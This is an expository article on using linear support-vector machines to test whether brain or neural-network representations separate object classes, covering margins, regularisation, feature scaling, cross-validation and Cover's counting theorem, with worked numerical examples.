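# Linear support-vector decoders as tests of whether a representation separates object classes

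## Representations, object classes and why a flat boundary matters

A linear support-vector machine (SVM) is a statistical method that sorts points into two classes with a flat boundary. Visual neuroscientists fit one to the firing rates of nerve cells in a brain area, and machine-learning researchers to the numbers an artificial neural network computes from a picture. Each point represents an image, and the classes are things like faces and cars. Researchers then test the SVM on images they did not use to fit it. They take a high score as evidence that the brain area or network puts the two classes on opposite sides of the boundary. This interpretation assumes a geometrical view of vision, in which recognising an object means determining which side of a surface a point lies on.

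### Images as points

A greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels wide and 28 high, has 784 brightness values. With these values as coordinates, the image is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Nobody can visualise such a space, but lines, distances and flat surfaces follow the same algebra there as in three dimensions.

A brain recording can also represent an image as a list of numbers. The experimenter shows the image and counts the spikes (electrical pulses) that each neuron fires in a short window afterwards, which gives one number per neuron. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a brain region's representation this way, with neurons as the axes and a pattern of activity as a point. An artificial deep network is a stack of layers, each of which typically takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function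 to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A layer's outputs are its representation of the image, and researchers often call them features.

Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, reserve the word "representation" for activity that serves to convey information within the brain, which implies that other neurons use it. A decoding study can start with a weaker definition, in which a representation is just the list of numbers by which the system encodes an image. Whether anything downstream uses the list is a separate question.

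### How one object becomes a surface

An object class is a set of images that should all receive the same label. The label can be as narrow as one person's face or as broad as "car". *How Does the Brain Solve Visual Object Recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) calls the narrow case identification and the broad one categorization. Both are hard because the same object can produce entirely different patterns on the retina depending on its position, distance, angle, lighting and background. Members of a category also differ in shape.

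When a face turns from left to right, the point that represents its image moves along a curve. If the head also nods, the possible points form a two-dimensional sheet. Changes of size, position and lighting add further dimensions. The full set of points, called the *object manifold*, has few dimensions compared with the space around it, but at the retina it bends sharply. For example, when a bright spot slides across the retina, each receptor in its path goes from dark to bright and back to dark, so the point moves out along one axis, turns back, and moves out along another. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) applies the term to both brains and deep networks. In practice, the manifold for a class of photographs such as "dog" is the cloud of responses to many different dogs.

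### What a hyperplane can separate

A hyperplane is the flat boundary on which a weighted sum of the coordinates equals a threshold. For a point with coordinates x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and a constant b (the threshold with its sign reversed), it consists of all the points where

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b = 0.

A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The sum is positive on one side and negative on the other, so its sign shows which side a point is on. A *linear readout*, or linear decoder, computes the sum and reports the sign. Two classes are *linearly separable* if some choice of weights and b makes the sum positive for every point of one class and negative for every point of the other. If one such hyperplane exists, there are usually infinitely many, as Stanford University's *Margins and separating hyperplanes* points out. The linear SVM gives a rule for choosing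 one.

An equivalent test, which does not involve weights, is whether the convex hulls of the two classes overlap. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all; in two dimensions, a rubber band stretched round the points traces its edge. A finite set of images has a closed and bounded hull, so the theorem in Sherstov's *Separating hyperplane theorem* guarantees a hyperplane strictly between any two such hulls that do not overlap. If the hulls do overlap, no hyperplane can separate the classes.

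Linear separation can fail with only four points. Suppose a representation has two numbers, class A consists of (0, 0) and (1, 1), and class B consists of (0, 1) and (1, 0). The convex hulls of the two classes are the diagonals of a square, which cross, so no line separates A from B. If we add a third number, the product of the first two, class A becomes (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and class B becomes (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0). The sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ is then 0 for both members of A and 1 for both members of B, so a threshold of one half separates the classes. The third number adds no information, because it can be computed from the first two.

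In *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset*, Hajnal (2025) used a solver to check whether a flat boundary in raw pixel space could separate each pair of digits in a standard collection of 70,000 images. In the 60,000 training images, 38 of the 45 pairs are separable. The seven inseparable pairs include 4 and 9, and 3 and 8. No digit is separable from the other nine together, even though 0, 1 and 6 are each separable from every other digit individually.

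The results differ on the 10,000 test images, where all 45 pairs of digits are separable and seven of the ten digits are separable from the rest. Hajnal attributes this to the smaller sample. That must be at least partly right, because removing points never stops a hyperplane from separating two classes, and it may make separation possible where it wasn't before. Whether two classes are separable therefore depends on the particular set of points, and separability is easier to achieve when the set is small.

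### Information that is present and information that is explicit

People can usually tell a 4 from a 9, and Hajnal cites a group of neural networks that gets 99.91% of the test digits right. The pixels clearly contain the information needed to distinguish the digits, but not in a format that a weighted sum can use.

We can ask whether a representation carries any information about the class, and whether a linear readout can extract that information. Later processing cannot add class information that the representation lacks. According to DiCarlo and colleagues, the visual system cannot create information as signals pass through it, but reformats it to make it more *explicit*, by which they mean available to a simple weighted sum. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen define "explicit" in nearly the same way, as decodable by biological neurons in a single step.

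Tafazoli, Safaai and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of transformation-tolerant representations of visual objects in rat lateral extrastriate cortex*, measured the two quantities separately. They recorded from 771 units (single neurons or small clusters) in the visual cortex of 26 anaesthetised rats while showing ten objects at various positions, sizes, rotations and brightnesses. For each unit and each pair of objects, they first pooled 23 views of each object and computed the mutual information between spike count and object identity. This measures how much the count reduces uncertainty about which object was shown, and it is the upper limit on what any decoder could extract from the count. They then fitted a linear decoder, which for a single unit is one threshold on the spike count, and scored it on the same scale.

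The linear decoder recovered about 55% of the available information in the primary visual cortex and about 70% in area LL, the last area in the sequence studied. The rest was present in a form that a single threshold could not use. For example, if a neuron responds weakly to one object in some views and strongly in others, and always moderately to a second object, its spike count distinguishes the two objects, but no single threshold can separate them. These percentages come from pairs of objects with nearly equal brightness. Without that restriction, many units could have distinguished the objects by brightness alone, and the results would have revealed little about shape.

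### DiCarlo and Cox's untangling argument

In *Untangling invariant object recognition* (2007), DiCarlo and Cox argue that recognising an object means dividing a representation into a region where the object is present and a region where it is absent. A visual system could apply a very complicated rule directly to the retinal image, or re-represent the image in stages until a simple rule suffices. They grant that the difference is largely terminology computationally, but they prefer the staged description because it matches the anatomy. The ventral visual stream, the brain's main pathway for object recognition, runs from cortical area V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT), where damage can impair a monkey's ability to tell complex objects apart. The first wave of activity reaches IT about a tenth of a second after the image reaches the eye.

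DiCarlo and Cox give the example of two faces, Joe and Sam. They used models of the faces to generate images of 120 by 120 pixels, with mild changes in pose, position, size and lighting. Each image is a point in a 14,400-dimensional space, and the images of each face form a manifold. The two manifolds are so tangled that no hyperplane can separate them, but they do not cross. DiCarlo and Cox compare them to two sheets of paper crumpled together. Because no point belongs to both manifolds, the retinal representation contains the information needed to tell Joe from Sam, but not in a format that lets a hyperplane separate them.

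Two sets can have no points in common and still not be separable by a flat boundary. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) gives a short proof for two closed curves linked like rings in a chain. If a plane separated them, each ring could shrink to a point on its own side without meeting the other, which is impossible for linked rings. Any network whose features allow a flat boundary to separate the two curves must therefore have unlinked them.

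DiCarlo and Cox acknowledge an exception to this argument. Under heavy occlusion or extreme foreshortening, two different objects can produce the same image. Their manifolds then touch, and only prior assumptions about what is likely to be in the scene can distinguish the objects.

As evidence that the later stages do the untangling, DiCarlo and Cox point to an experiment in which linear decoders read an object's category from about 200 IT neurons despite changes in its position and size. The same decoders failed on a V1 population of equal size. The V1 population was simulated, so the contrast is weaker than one between two sets of recordings, but it still counts against the idea that the decoder alone explains the success with IT.

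DiCarlo and Cox also simulated neural responses to Joe and Sam in both areas. The manifolds stayed tangled with 500 model V1 neurons, built as edge filters with a firing threshold, but became separable with 500 model IT neurons. DiCarlo and Cox set the IT neurons' tuning to identity and pose by hand, since nobody knew how to compute such responses from real images. The simulation therefore cannot explain how the brain untangles the manifolds. It does show that a population of neurons can separate the two objects even if each neuron has only limited tolerance to changes of view. The two manifolds end up flat and aligned with each other, and a different weighted sum of the responses can still read the pose.

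There are two reasons to insist on a linear decoder. The first is biological, since a neuron can plausibly compute a thresholded weighted sum in one step, with the strengths of its synapses as the weights. The second is that a sufficiently elaborate decoder could in principle recognise Joe from the retinal image itself, so its success on IT would reveal little about IT. A linear decoder cannot untangle manifolds, so it can succeed only if the representation has already untangled them.

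A hyperplane accepts every point on one side of it, including points far from Joe's manifold. DiCarlo and Cox argue that this matters little because no image could produce most of those points. Firing rates have a minimum and a maximum, and neurons with shared inputs cannot vary independently.

Brain recordings have since shown something close to the four-point example. *From sensory to perceptual manifolds* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 93 neurons from area V2 of two macaques that watched moving dots. The dots created an illusory contour, tilted left or right. Three features of the motion defined each of the eight patterns. In the space of those features, the left-tilted and right-tilted patterns alternate at the corners of a cube, so no plane separates them. Yet a linear SVM decoded the tilt from V2 activity about as accurately as it decoded the three features, for which its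 accuracy was above 75%. The tilt became decodable about 30 milliseconds later than the features did. Ma and colleagues describe the extra dimension mathematically with products of the original features, like the third number above. They use "linearly separable" more loosely than the strict definition, though, since an accuracy of this order on noisy single trials means that many points fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

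Deep networks trained to recognise objects show a similar progression. Li and colleagues report that class manifolds become easier to separate from layer to layer, with the steepest change in the last stages. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) tracked linear classifiers inside a vision transformer, a network that has to learn from data which parts of an image belong together. In the network's early stages, however, linear separability rose at the start of training and then fell, while the later stages kept improving.

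### Training images and test images

Fitting a hyperplane to a set of images and then scoring it on the same set is a mistake. *Cross-validation*, a guide for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that a decoder that just repeated the labels it had been given would score perfectly but couldn't predict labels for new images. Researchers therefore fit the hyperplane to a *training set* and measure its accuracy on a separate *test set*. In the guide's example, a linear SVM fitted to measurements of 90 iris flowers correctly classifies 96% of another 60.

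When an experiment has few images, holding some back for testing leaves even fewer for fitting the decoder. *Cross-validation* uses every image for both. The experimenter divides the data into, say, five parts, fits the decoder on four, scores it on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served once as the test set. On the iris data the five scores range from 96% to 100% and average 98%. The experimenter also picks some settings by hand, such as the penalty an SVM puts on margin violations. Trying many values and keeping the one with the best test score lets the test set influence the fitting. The usual remedy is to choose the setting by cross-validation within the training set and to use the test set only once, at the end.

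The result also depends on which images are in the test set. If the training set contains most views of a car and the test set contains a few views in between, the decoder only has to generalize to views similar to those it was trained on. Tafazoli and colleagues ran a stricter test, training the decoder on a single view of each object and testing it on the other views. They caution that high linear separability in a population of neurons does not guarantee success on this test. To find out whether the decoder generalizes to new cars, an experimenter has to keep every view of some cars out of the training set. For medical data with several samples per patient, the scikit-learn documentation likewise recommends keeping all of a patient's samples on the same side of the split.

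## How a linear support-vector machine is fitted, and what its regulariser does

A linear SVM separates two classes with the hyperplane that is furthest from the nearest training points. If a few points would make that distance very small, or make separation impossible, the SVM can leave them on the wrong side and incur a penalty that the experimenter sets. The decoder's accuracy therefore depends partly on this penalty. It also depends on the units of the features.

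### The widest margin

The readout gives an image with representation x the score w·x + b, where w·x is a weighted sum of the numbers in x and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines the predicted class. Each training image has a label y, which is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, so y(w·x + b) is positive exactly when the readout classifies the image correctly.

The distance from x to the hyperplane is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖, the norm of the weights, is the square root of the sum of their squares. Doubling w and b doubles every score but doesn't move the boundary, so the scale is a free choice. The usual convention gives the nearest training points a score of +1 or −1. Their distance from the boundary, which is the margin, is then 1/‖w‖, and the widest margin comes from the smallest weights. This gives the *hard-margin* problem:

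minimise ½‖w‖², subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training image i.

Suppose a representation has two features, the positive class consists of (2, 0) and (2, 1), and the negative class consists of (0, 0) and (0, 1). The constraint for (2, 0) is 2w₁ + b ≥ 1, and the constraint for (0, 0) is b ≤ −1, so w₁ must be at least 1. The smallest weights that meet all four constraints are w = (1, 0), with b = −1. The boundary is the vertical line where the first feature equals 1, halfway between the classes, and the margin is 1.

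In *Support-Vector Networks*, Cortes and Vapnik (1995) call the training points that determine the boundary *support vectors*. These points have a score of exactly +1 or −1, and the weights are a combination of them alone. In the example, all four points lie on the margin. Adding another negative at (−5, 0) would not change the fit, because its score would already be below −1.

There is also a statistical reason to choose the widest margin. If the hyperplane separates the training points without error, its expected error rate on new points is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training points. The number of features does not appear in this bound. Cortes and Vapnik report a ratio as low as 0.03 on a real problem, where the hyperplane generalised well in a space of a billion dimensions. With only four points, all of them on the margin, the ratio is 1, so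 the bound is uninformative.

### A price for violations

The hard-margin problem has no solution if the classes are inseparable. Even if they are separable, one stray point can determine the boundary. Cortes and Vapnik therefore allow violations. Minimising the number of training errors would be the obvious way to do this, but it is computationally intractable in general, so they add up the sizes of the violations instead. The standard measure of size is the *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)). It is zero for a point on or beyond its margin, 1 for a point on the boundary, and larger still for a point on the wrong side. The *soft-margin* SVM minimises

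½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)).

The first term is the regulariser, and C sets the penalty for a violation. A small C penalises violations only lightly, so the weights stay small. Raising C shifts the balance towards fitting every training point.

Suppose the example has a fifth training point, a negative at (1.5, 0.5). This could be an image of the negative class that drove the first neuron unusually hard. Any vertical line between 1.5 and 2 still separates the classes, but the gap is only 0.5 wide. Separating all five points shrinks the margin to 0.25, which raises the first weight to 4 and the regulariser from 0.5 to 8. If the boundary stays at 1, the new point is on the wrong side and has a hinge loss of 1.5. At C = 2, the objective is then 0.5 + 2 × 1.5 = 3.5, much lower than the 8 for separating every point.

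The points are symmetric about the line where the second feature is 0.5, so the second weight is zero for every value of C, and we write w for the first. For C between 2 and 8, the best solution keeps both positives at a score of exactly 1, so b = 1 − 2w and the new point has a hinge loss of 2 − w/2. The objective is then ½w² + C(2 − w/2), which is smallest at w = C/2. Above C = 8, no point violates the margin, so the solution stops changing.

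| C | First weight | b | Boundary on the first feature | Training points on the correct side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | −1 | 4 | 3 of 5 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 of 5 |
| 4 | 2 | −3 | 1.5 | 4 of 5, with the new point exactly on the boundary |
| 8 or more | 4 | −7 | 1.75 | 5 of 5 |

The five points are linearly separable in every row, but an experimenter who fits the SVM at C = 2 and sees 80% accuracy on the training points might conclude that they are not. Checking strict separability requires the hard-margin problem, a very large C, or a solver like the one Hajnal used on the digits.

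Whether a large C is better for decoding depends on how typical the fifth point is. If it was a fluke, the boundary at 1 is better, because the boundary at 1.75 will misclassify any positive image whose first feature falls slightly below its usual value. If negative images often land near 1.5, the boundary at 1.75 is better. Five points are too few to tell which is true, so experimenters choose the C that gives the best accuracy on images left out of the fit.

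At C = 0.1 the boundary lies beyond all the points, so the decoder puts every image in the negative class, which is the larger one. Rifkin, Pontil and Verri (1999), in *A Note on Support Vector Machine Degeneracy*, analyse the extreme case, where the optimal weights are all zero and the SVM assigns every future point to the class with more training data. They also show that adding one suitably placed point can always make a training problem degenerate in this way. A decoder may therefore put every image in the same class because of a poor choice of C or unequal class sizes, even when the representation is good.

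Burges and Crisp prove in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution* that the soft-margin weights are always unique but that b sometimes isn't. With the original four points and C = 0.1, the first weight is 0.4, and any b from −1 to 0.2 gives the same objective value. The boundary can then be anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5, and some of these positions put a whole class on the wrong side. If C is the same for every point, b can be non-unique only when the two classes have equally many support vectors. Burges and Crisp expect this to be rare, but strongly regularising a balanced dataset can produce it.

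### Squared hinge loss, the constant b and several classes

Many decoding studies square each point's hinge loss before summing. A single large violation then adds more to the loss than several small ones with the same total. On the five points at C = 2, the squared version gives a first weight of 1.6 and a boundary at 1.625, with every point on the correct side. The new point and both positives still violate their margins, but each by less than 1. The ordinary hinge loss at the same C put the boundary at 1 and misclassified one point. Burges and Crisp show that the squared version always has a unique solution, so b is no longer ambiguous.

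The squared hinge is the default loss in LIBLINEAR, a widely used program that Fan, Chang and colleagues wrote for large datasets (*LIBLINEAR*, 2008). In its documentation, "L1-SVM" means an SVM with the ordinary hinge loss and "L2-SVM" means one with the squared hinge loss. Other papers use nearly identical names for the penalty on the weights, so "an L1 SVM" can mean two different decoders.

LIBLINEAR also leaves out b by default, which forces the boundary through the origin. Fan and colleagues justify this by noting that high-dimensional data give similar accuracy with and without b. In two dimensions, leaving it out can matter a great deal, because one of the example's negatives, (0, 0), would lie on every possible boundary. A user can restore b by giving each image an extra feature with a constant value B. The regulariser then penalises the weight on this feature too. A larger B reduces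 the penalty for a given shift of the boundary. Since version 2.40, some of the program's fitting methods can exempt b from the penalty. Two laboratories could therefore fit "a linear SVM with C = 1" to the same recordings and get different boundaries.

For more than two classes, the usual method is *one-versus-rest*. The experimenter fits one SVM per class, treating that class as positive and all others as negative, and assigns a new image to the class with the highest score. The highest score can identify the right class even if no hyperplane separates that class from all the rest. Hajnal's finding that no digit is separable from the other nine therefore doesn't rule out an accurate linear readout of digits.

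However, fitting the classes separately does not adjust their scores relative to one another. Suppose three classes have one image each, at 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature x. With a large C, the three SVMs have scores 1 − 2x, −1 and 2x − 3. The middle image gets −1 from all three, so the result is a tie. Raising the middle class's constant score from −1 to 0 would classify all three images correctly, but the separate fits don't make that change. LIBLINEAR also offers a method by Crammer and Singer that fits all the classes jointly and penalises an image unless its correct class outscores each of the others by at least 1.

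### Choosing C

Researchers usually choose C by cross-validation within the training set, trying a range of values such as powers of ten. They then fit the model on the whole training set using the value with the best average score. If the division into training and test sets also rotates, the procedure is called *nested cross-validation*, in which an inner loop chooses C and an outer loop measures accuracy.

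Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders*, tested how much the choice of C matters on 31 two-class problems from eight datasets, with between 80 and about 400 observations per problem. The problems ranged from telling faces from houses to predicting whether a person had managed to stop an action. Nearly all the data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. For each problem, they set aside half the data ten times, selected the 20% of voxels with the strongest effects in the other half, and fitted decoders with C = 1, with C = 1,000, and with C chosen by nested cross-validation.

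For SVMs with the ordinary squared-weight penalty, tuning C was generally no better than leaving it at 1, and accuracy hardly changed over a wide range of values of C. The worked example has a similar plateau, since every C above 8 gives the same boundary. On difficult problems the default beat tuning, probably because the inner cross-validation loop had too little data to identify a good value. Varoquaux and colleagues found that cross-validated accuracy could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low, so a small peak in the accuracy curve is often noise.

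Some researchers keep the default of C = 1. *Prefrontal and parieto-occipital neural signatures of evidence accumulation*, a study that used fMRI to predict which patients with depression would respond to computerised therapy, fitted LIBLINEAR's squared-hinge SVM with this value after standardising the features. The results of Varoquaux and colleagues support this choice for data of that kind, but do not establish that it is right for firing rates or network features, which can have very different scales.

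The same value of C can give different amounts of regularisation in two experiments. The hinge losses are summed over training images, so presenting every image twice has the same effect as doubling C. If one decoder has more training images than another, the two therefore also differ in regularisation, unless the experimenter retunes or rescales C. More generally, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) point out in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* that the size and choice of the training set can strongly affect cross-validated accuracy.

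### Why the units of the features matter

Suppose an experimenter multiplies every representation by an invertible matrix A, so that x becomes Ax, for example to change the units or mix the features reversibly. For any weights w, the new weights w′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w give every image the same weighted sum as before. Each old hyperplane therefore has a counterpart that divides the images in the same way, so the multiplication doesn't change whether the classes are linearly separable.

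But w′ usually has a different norm from w, and the regulariser penalises the norm. In the four-point example, dividing the first feature by ten moves the positives to (0.2, 0) and (0.2, 1), as would happen if the experimenter counted a neuron's spikes per tenth of a second instead of per second. Separating the points in the same way now requires w = (10, 0), which raises the regulariser from 0.5 to 50.

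With all five points, the change of units alters the decoder's accuracy. Every solution has the same hinge losses as before but a regulariser a hundred times larger, so fitting at a given C is equivalent to fitting at C/100 in the old units. At C = 8, the original decoder classified all five training points correctly. After the change, the decoder fitted at C = 8 is equivalent to the original fitted at C = 0.08, and it assigns every point to the negative class. Its training accuracy falls from 100% to 60%, although the representation contains the same information and the classes are just as separable. Setting C to 800 restores the original boundary.

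If every feature shrinks by the same factor, a search over a wide enough range of C will compensate. If the factors differ, no single value of C can undo the change in general, because the regulariser now penalises reliance on some features more, relative to others. If one neuron's firing rate varies between 0 and 100 spikes per second and another's between 0 and 5, the first needs only a twentieth of the weight to have the same influence on the score. An SVM fitted to the raw rates therefore relies more on strongly responding neurons than their information about the class justifies. Only rotations and reflections of the feature space leave the norm of every weight vector unchanged.

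*Standardising* removes the differences in scale by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed from the training images alone. In terms of the original weights, this multiplies each squared weight in the regulariser by the variance of its feature. But it also gives a neuron that barely responds to any image, and whose activity is therefore mostly noise, the same spread as an informative one.

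*Whitening* also removes the correlations between features, so that the training images have the same variance in every direction. The regulariser then penalises the variance of the scores across the training images. An invertible linear map applied before whitening has no effect on the fit, because it changes the whitened data by at most a rotation. But whitening amplifies the directions in which the data vary least, and those may be mostly noise. If there are more features than training images, a full whitening typically puts every training image at the same distance from every other, so the distances contain no information about the classes.

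Dimension reduction carries a greater risk because it is not invertible. Principal component analysis, the most common method, keeps the directions in which the data vary most, without regard to the labels. Multiplying the second feature in the four-point example by ten puts the positives at (2, 0) and (2, 10) and the negatives at (0, 0) and (0, 10), which makes the second feature the direction of greatest variance. If the experimenter keeps only that component, both classes consist of the values 0 and 10, and no decoder can tell them apart. Dimension reduction may still improve accuracy on new images when the directions it removes contain little except noise.

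When Varoquaux and colleagues repeated their analysis without dividing each voxel's signal by its standard deviation, tuning C made more difference to accuracy. Their explanation is that standardising makes datasets more alike, so a fixed value such as C = 1 is more likely to suit all of them. The plateau they found therefore depends partly on how they prepared the data.

### Penalising absolute weights

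The regulariser ½‖w‖² is an *L2 penalty*. An *L1 penalty* uses the sum of the absolute weights, |w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|, and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Suppose two neurons respond identically and the decoder needs a total weight of 1 on the pair. The L2 penalty is 0.5 if one neuron has all the weight and 0.25 if each has half, so the best solution splits the weight equally. The L1 penalty is 1 in both cases, so small amounts of noise can determine which of the two neurons the decoder uses. Varoquaux and colleagues observe the same instability among neighbouring voxels, whose signals are similar.

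The choice of penalty can matter more than the choice of C. Fifteen of the 31 problems came from an fMRI dataset in which people looked at faces, houses, cats and objects, and the decoder was trained and tested on the same person. On all fifteen, the SVM with an L1 penalty was more accurate than the one with an L2 penalty, by 4 to 14 percentage points. It distinguished faces from houses with 96% accuracy, compared with 88% for the L2 version. The other 16 problems required the decoder to generalise to new people, and the L2 version was more accurate on 14 of them, usually by a few points. The experimenters tuned C in both cases. The reason for the reversal isn't clear, though a few informative voxels in one person's brain may not line up with the same voxels in another's.

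Both decoders are linear and used the same responses to faces and houses, so 88% was not the highest accuracy a linear decoder could achieve from those responses. The accuracy of one linear decoder is only a lower bound on what the best one would achieve.

An L1 penalty also depends on the choice of axes, so even rotating them can change the result. This dependence makes sense if the axes are neurons and the hypothesis is that only a few of them carry information about the class. After principal component analysis, though, the same penalty selects a few components, each of which may involve every neuron.

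### Logistic regression, least squares and class means

Other linear decoders differ from the SVM mainly in how they treat points at different distances from the boundary. *Logistic regression* replaces the hinge loss with log(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the score. This loss has nearly the same shape but never reaches zero, so even points far on the correct side slightly influence the fit. Varoquaux and colleagues found that logistic regression and the SVM performed similarly overall with the same penalty.

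*Least squares* fits the scores to the labels by minimising the sum of (y − s)². It penalises a score of 3 for a positive image as heavily as a score of −1, though a score of 3 is well on the correct side of the boundary. Least squares can therefore fail to separate separable training data even without a regulariser, as it does on the five points, where it puts the boundary at about 1.33 and misclassifies the negative at 1.5.

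The simplest of these decoders averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the nearer average. Its weights are the difference between the two class means. On the five points, the means are 2 and 0.5 on the first feature, so the boundary lies at 1.25 and the new negative is again on the wrong side. *Fisher's linear discriminant* improves on this by multiplying the difference in means by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which reduces the weight on directions where images of the same class vary a lot.

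When C is small enough and the classes are balanced, the SVM's weights point in the same direction as the class-mean decoder's. Every training point then violates its margin, so the hinge loss is linear for every point and the optimal weights are C Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. With n images in each class, this is Cn times the difference between the class means. For the original four points and C = 0.1, it gives (0.4, 0), as before. For balanced classes, raising C therefore moves the direction of the weights from the difference between the means towards the hard-margin solution (if the data are separable), and the boundary depends on fewer points.

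*Comparative Study of SVM Methods Combined with Voxel Selection* describes the SVM as the most effective decoder in earlier fMRI research. A more careful comparison, *Comparison of multivariate classifiers and response normalizations for pattern-information fMRI* (2010), tested six decoders on the same recordings from early visual cortex and inferior temporal cortex, made while people viewed objects from several categories. The linear SVM and Fisher's discriminant did best overall. The discriminant used a shrinkage estimate of the covariance matrix, which stabilises the matrix when there are few images. A decoder that assigns each response to the class whose average pattern correlates with it most strongly often did about as well. Decoders with curved boundaries never did better than the linear ones and sometimes did significantly worse, which suggests overfitting.

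In that experiment, dividing each voxel's response by an estimate of its noise also appeared to help. This fits the analysis of units above, because the division rescales the axes. Normalising the mean and standard deviation of the responses had no significant effect. Using fewer voxels, selected for their visual responsiveness, tended to help all six decoders. The experiment had about an hour of recording per person. Simpler decoders have an advantage with so little data, which could shrink in a larger dataset.

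### Logistic regression without a regulariser

If the experimenter leaves out the regulariser, the choice of fitting algorithm still affects the result on separable data, because unregularised logistic regression has no finite solution there. Once some weights separate the classes, doubling them increases every correct score and reduces the loss, so the weights can keep growing forever. The simplest fitting algorithm is gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.

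Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weights converges to the hard-margin SVM solution. The starting point does not matter, provided the steps are small enough. After t steps, the weights are

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ is the hard-margin solution and ρ(t) is a remainder that grows much more slowly than log t. For almost all datasets it stays bounded.

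This is because each point's pull on the weights shrinks roughly as e^(−ys). If two training points on the correct side have scores of 1 and 2, the nearer one pulls about 2.7 times as hard. After the weights have grown tenfold, the scores are 10 and 20, and the nearer point pulls about 22,000 times as hard. Eventually only the points closest to the boundary have any effect, so the weights become a combination of support vectors, as in the SVM. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses this result to explain why the unregularised decoder can still generalise well, since standard statistical bounds are tighter for classifiers with a large margin.

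The theorem covers boundaries through the origin. If the experimenter adds b as a constant feature, the limit is the SVM that also penalises b², which can differ from the standard SVM. In the five-point example the two SVMs coincide, and gradient descent approaches the boundary at 1.75.

After t steps, the training loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, but for almost all datasets the error in the weight vector's direction has fallen only as 1/log t, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves that error. In practice the number of steps therefore acts as a regulariser, and two researchers who both report "unregularised logistic regression" may have different boundaries because they stopped after different numbers of steps.

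Whether training reaches the maximum-margin boundary also depends on the algorithm and the shape of the loss. Soudry and colleagues ran Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, on a small dataset with one feature multiplied by 20. After two million passes through the data, Adam had separated the classes but had not converged to this boundary, whereas gradient descent was approaching it. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) examines which losses lead to the maximum margin and how fast. Soudry and colleagues report from this follow-up work that losses with polynomial or heavier tails do not lead to the maximum margin.

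The result is also relevant to training image-recognition networks, whose last layer is usually a logistic readout with several classes. Soudry and colleagues proved a multiclass version, in which the limit is an SVM that fits all the classes jointly. It applies to the last layer if the features below it have stopped changing and are linearly separable. They also trained a whole network, to which the theorem doesn't strictly apply, on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Between passes 400 and 4,000 through the data, the error on held-out images fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the logistic loss on the same images rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The loss rose because the weights kept growing, which gave the network's remaining mistakes larger and larger scores. Stopping when the held-out loss began to rise would have been too early, so Soudry and colleagues recommend monitoring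 the error rate instead.

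## What accuracy on unseen images shows about separability

High accuracy on held-out images is evidence that the boundary the SVM found will classify new images well. This is different from linear separability, which could mean that a hyperplane divides the images in the experiment, or that one divides the whole classes, including all the images the experimenter never showed. If two classes overlap slightly, they are not linearly separable, but a fitted boundary may still classify 99% of new images correctly. A decoder fitted to only five images may also do badly on new ones even when some other hyperplane separates the classes perfectly.

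Test accuracy measures how well the fitted boundary generalises to images drawn in the same way as the test images. Even a perfect score doesn't prove that the whole classes are separable. If a decoder classifies all 392 test images correctly, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is still about 0.76%.

A finite sample can rule out separability, though, because if no hyperplane separates the sample, none separates the classes it came from. If the labels are right, Hajnal's seven inseparable pairs of digits therefore show that those pairs of classes are not linearly separable in raw pixels. For example, no hyperplane has all possible 4s on one side and all possible 9s on the other. A separable sample is much weaker evidence that the classes are separable, and sometimes it is no evidence at all.

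### Cover's counting theorem

There are 2ᵖ ways to divide p points into two classes. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a formula for how many of these labellings a hyperplane can produce. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it for hyperplanes through the origin of an N-dimensional space. The points must be in *general position*, which means that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of separable labellings is then

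C(p, N) = 2 [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)],

where (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a, and is zero if b is larger than a.

The proof adds one point at a time. If a hyperplane that separates a labelling of the first p points can pass through the new point, a tiny shift either way puts that point in either class, so the old labelling produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so C(p, N−1) of the C(p, N) old labellings produce two. Hence C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), the same rule that generates Pascal's triangle. Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometry, in two and three dimensions, to a theorem that Steiner proved in 1826.

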